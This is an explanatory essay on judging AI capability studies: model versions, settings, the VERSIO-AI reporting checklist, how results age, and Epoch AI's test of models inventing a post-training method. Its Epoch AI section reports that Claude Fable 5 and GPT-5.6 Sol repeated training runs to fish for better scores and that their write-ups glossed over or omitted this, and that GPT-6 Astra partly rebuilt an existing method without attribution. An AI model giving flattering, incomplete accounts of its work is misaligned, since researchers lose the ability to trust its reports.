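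A reader can then check whether a stronger model was available at the time of the test. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, a month before the imaginary test. Gringras and Salahshoor's online tool, FrontierLag, takes a paper's DOI (its permanent identifier) and reports how far the tested model was behind the best one, whether a stronger model in its family existed, and which settings the paper left out. The tool ranks models by general ability, so it can miss a specialist medical model that is better at diagnosis.

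### Settings and the soundness of the test

The settings that matter most are the reasoning mode, tools, scaffold, token budget and number of attempts. If a paper doesn't mention a setting, the reader should treat it as unknown, not as switched off. For instance, if a paper doesn't mention web access, the reader can't tell whether the model worked out a diagnosis or looked it up.

A reader can then check whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of scores against computing used, because the high end shows what well-funded users could achieve and the low end shows what people with little money could. If a paper gives only one budget, a high share of failures that ended at the limit suggests that a larger budget might have raised the score, though it does not always turn those failures into successes. The diagnosis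 study has no curve because the model gave one short answer per case. The researchers did not try a second attempt or a follow-up question, either of which might have helped.

The main flaws in a test that can inflate a score are contamination and shortcuts, while wrong answer keys and unanswerable questions can lower it. The physicians' 80% suggests that most of the 200 cases contained enough information for a diagnosis. The other 40 may have been hard, or they may have lacked essential information, such as a laboratory result.

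### Newer results

The best newer evidence is a run of the same test on a current model, preferably with the old model alongside it. A newer study of the same subject is weaker evidence. *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, from April 2026, tested diagnosis with two much more recent models. But its scores aren't directly comparable with the 52%, because its cases may be easier or harder.

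The scoring can also change between versions of a test. In February 2026, a researcher at Epoch AI tried to hand over his own work to AI, and it failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models scored 65% on average by October. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Epoch AI had expanded the set of tasks and the later score gave credit for partly finished work. In November, Hong tested still newer models and found that none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. A reader who cited only the February result would have missed real progress, and the 65% alone could make the models seem ready to do the job.

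After these checks, the diagnosis study supports a sentence such as this:

> In September 2025, GPT-4o mini, with one plain prompt per case and no tools, correctly diagnosed 52% of 200 written cases, compared with 80% for physicians.

The researchers did not test stronger models that were available. The result does not show that AI fails at diagnosis, or that it can now diagnose as well as a physician.

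### The VERSIO-AI checklist

Readers could skip much of this work if authors reported the details themselves. Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for such reporting. The last column of the table shows what the diagnosis paper could have reported.

| Item | What authors should report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (core) | The developer's exact identifier for the model | gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 |
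| 2 | The provider and how the authors reached the model | OpenAI's API |
| 3 | When they ran the test | 8 to 12 September 2025 |
| 4 | The model's tier within its family, and why they chose it | The smaller version of GPT-4o, chosen for its price |
| 5 (core) | Whether the claim concerns the frontier, models in ordinary use or one tier | This tier only |
| 6 | What they compared the model with | 20 physicians, on the same cases |
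| 7 (core) | Whether the reasoning mode was on | Not applicable (the model has none) |
| 8 | The reasoning effort or budget | Not applicable |
| 9 | Tools and access to outside information | None |
| 10 | The scaffold and number of turns | No scaffold, one turn |
| 11 | The prompting strategy | A plain question without examples |
| 12 | The sampling settings and number of runs | Temperature 0 (minimal randomness), one run per case |
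| 13 | Whether the conclusion fits the evidence, with suitable caveats | "GPT-4o mini did worse than physicians" |

The three core items would take about two sentences in most papers, and Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject papers that omit them. Item 5 bears most directly on claims about "AI". A paper on a small, cheap model fails this item if it claims to describe the frontier, but can pass if it claims to describe models in ordinary use. A paper on an obsolete model can also pass if it describes the model accurately. The checklist therefore helps readers see what a result applies to, but they still need to check whether the result is current.

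Medicine already has several reporting guidelines for AI. CONSORT-AI covers clinical trials, SPIRIT-AI covers trial protocols, STARD-AI covers diagnostic accuracy and DECIDE-AI covers early tests of systems that support clinical decisions. TRIPOD-LLM is the closest to VERSIO-AI. Its 19 main items and 50 subitems include reporting a model's name, version and snapshot date.

Gringras and Salahshoor argue that none of these guidelines fits the most common kind of study, in which researchers test how well an existing model does a task. That seems overstated for medicine. The study of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 was roughly of that kind, and its authors completed a TRIPOD-LLM checklist. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, which introduces a checklist for studies of medical summaries, describes TRIPOD-LLM as covering a wide range of tasks. REFINE, another medical checklist, asks for the model's version, release date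 and training cutoff. VERSIO-AI contributes more in fields outside medicine, such as law and education, and through its questions about the model's tier and the scope of the claim. Its authors would prefer that existing guidelines adopt its items.

VERSIO-AI is still a proposal, and Gringras and Salahshoor expect to revise items 5 and 12 after public comment. Its documents differ on which omissions should lead to rejection. The paper lists items 1, 5 and 7, while the separate specification and the journal template list items 1 and 3. The test date seems worth adding to the core items, because a version identifier dates the model but not the test.

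Authors can complete the checklist and still run a poor test. If they describe a bad prompt accurately, readers still won't know how much a better one would have helped. None of the 13 item titles mentions contamination, faulty scoring or the total token budget. Item 8 covers only the reasoning budget, which can be a small part of the total. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per model call but 5 to 30 million tokens for a whole attempt. There is also no evidence yet that the checklist changes what authors write. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in 2028, but they say that attributing any change to the checklist would need a different study.

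### How different findings age

Among reported results, a sound demonstration that a model can do something holds up best over time. Newer models usually match it, and if they don't, the old result still shows that AI once did the task. However, users can't benefit from an ability that existed only in a model the developer has withdrawn.

The claim "AI cannot do this" is the most likely to become outdated, because one success refutes it. The narrower claim that GPT-4o mini did not do it in September 2025 stays true whatever later models do.

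Error rates also go out of date quickly, and they can rise as well as fall. GPT-4o mini was wrong in 48% of the imaginary cases. A hospital can't use that figure to plan checks on a current model, which may make fewer mistakes overall but on different patients. As in the prime-number test, an update can even reverse which questions a model gets wrong.

A comparison between two methods can also become outdated, even if both were tested on the same model, because newer models may benefit more from one method than the other. Asking for step-by-step reasoning once gave a large advantage over asking a plain question, but the advantage shrank when models began to reason by default. AISI similarly found that newer models gained less from restarting a task. A comparison is worth repeating whenever a new model already does part of what one of the methods was meant to add.

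An explanation of a model's failure stays true longest when the cause lies outside the model. If two diseases look identical without a blood test and the case description omits the result, no later model can reliably tell them apart from that description. An explanation such as "the model loses track of long instructions" could stop being true with the next release. It is still more useful than a bare failure rate, because other researchers can use it to predict where a newer model should fail and test that prediction.

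### Epoch AI's test of invention

The diagnosis paper leaves out nearly everything a reader needs. Epoch AI gave much more detail when it tested whether models could invent a training method, but its result still needs careful wording. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each, but no internet access. The models had to develop a new post-training technique that improved on a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method invented by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

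GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods after similar training times and excluded improvements that broke the spirit of the task, the figure fell to 15%. The full report (Owen, 2026) gives Fable 5's figure as 2%, which is practically no gain.

Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's omitted its own. A reader who relied on these write-ups would have set the capability floor too high.

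Epoch AI also checked for newer results by testing GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out before it had finished the write-up. Both did better, but neither fully matched SDPO, although SDPO seemed to be in both models' training data. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO without attribution. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it, then gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short of the original score when given the text of the SDPO paper.

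If a model that already knew about SDPO had matched the method's score, the result would have shown nothing about whether the model could invent such a method. The model fell short, which suggests that carrying out an idea was a bottleneck, as well as coming up with one. This explanation may still hold when the percentages are out of date, and Epoch AI can test it again by giving later models the paper.

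The evidence supports these two sentences:

In tests published in October 2026, two models were given 3,000 GPU-hours each and compared with one human-devised training method they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the method's gain, after adjustment for slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which probably knew the method, did better but also fell short of it.

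Owen and Bye go further and conclude that AI is far from automating AI research. Other evidence may support that, but this test used a single, demanding target. SDPO is a published success, and many human teams with 3,000 GPU-hours would probably also fail to invent something as good. Epoch AI plans to repeat the test with more methods. These will have to be ones the models haven't seen, because newer models can no longer take the original test fairly.

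### "Newer models would do better"

Anyone can make this reply to any negative result, and it is often right. But if its supporters would accept no evidence against it, it explains away every failure equally well, and a reader can't learn anything from it about a particular one.

Someone who objects that a published result understates what AI can do should name the model or set-up that would do better and the weakness of the test it would remove. The best support is a rerun of the test with that model or set-up. Failing that, a trend in scores on the same test or a record of failures caused by missing tools gives some reason to believe the objection. The objector should also say what result would count against the claim. If no existing model can do the task, "newer models would do better" is a forecast and should include a date and a probability.

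Rough arithmetic can show whether the objection is plausible. On a logistic curve like the one behind the ECI, going from GPT-4o mini's 52% to the physicians' 80% takes a gain in ability of

(ln(0.80/0.20) − ln(0.52/0.48)) / a ≈ 1.31 / a

where a is the steepness of the test. That is about 6 ECI points if the test is as steep as ARC-AGI and 16 if it is as shallow as WeirdML. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year up to April 2026. If it kept that pace, the best models gained about 30 points in the 29 months after GPT-4o mini's release, so a leading model would probably match the physicians. The estimate assumes that diagnosis improves along with general ability and that missing information doesn't cap the score. It is a good reason to run the test again, but it can't replace the result.

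Anyone defending a negative finding needs evidence that matches the claim. A claim about one model requires only a sound test of that model. A claim about what AI couldn't do at the time requires a test of the best models then available, with a serious attempt to get their best performance. A claim about what AI can't do now requires a test of current models, however good the original study was.

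The absence of that check matters more when the check is cheap. Running 200 written cases through a current model is cheap, so a defender who still says "AI fails at diagnosis" and an objector who says the problem is solved both have little excuse for not trying it. Repeating Epoch AI's experiment costs thousands of dollars and requires a method that the models have not seen, so it is reasonable to keep citing the October result, with its date, until someone can repeat the test.

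The objection can also be wrong. After the October result from Epoch AI's tests on its own work, someone could have predicted that the next models would meet the standard for an employee. Hong tested Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra the following month, and neither met it.
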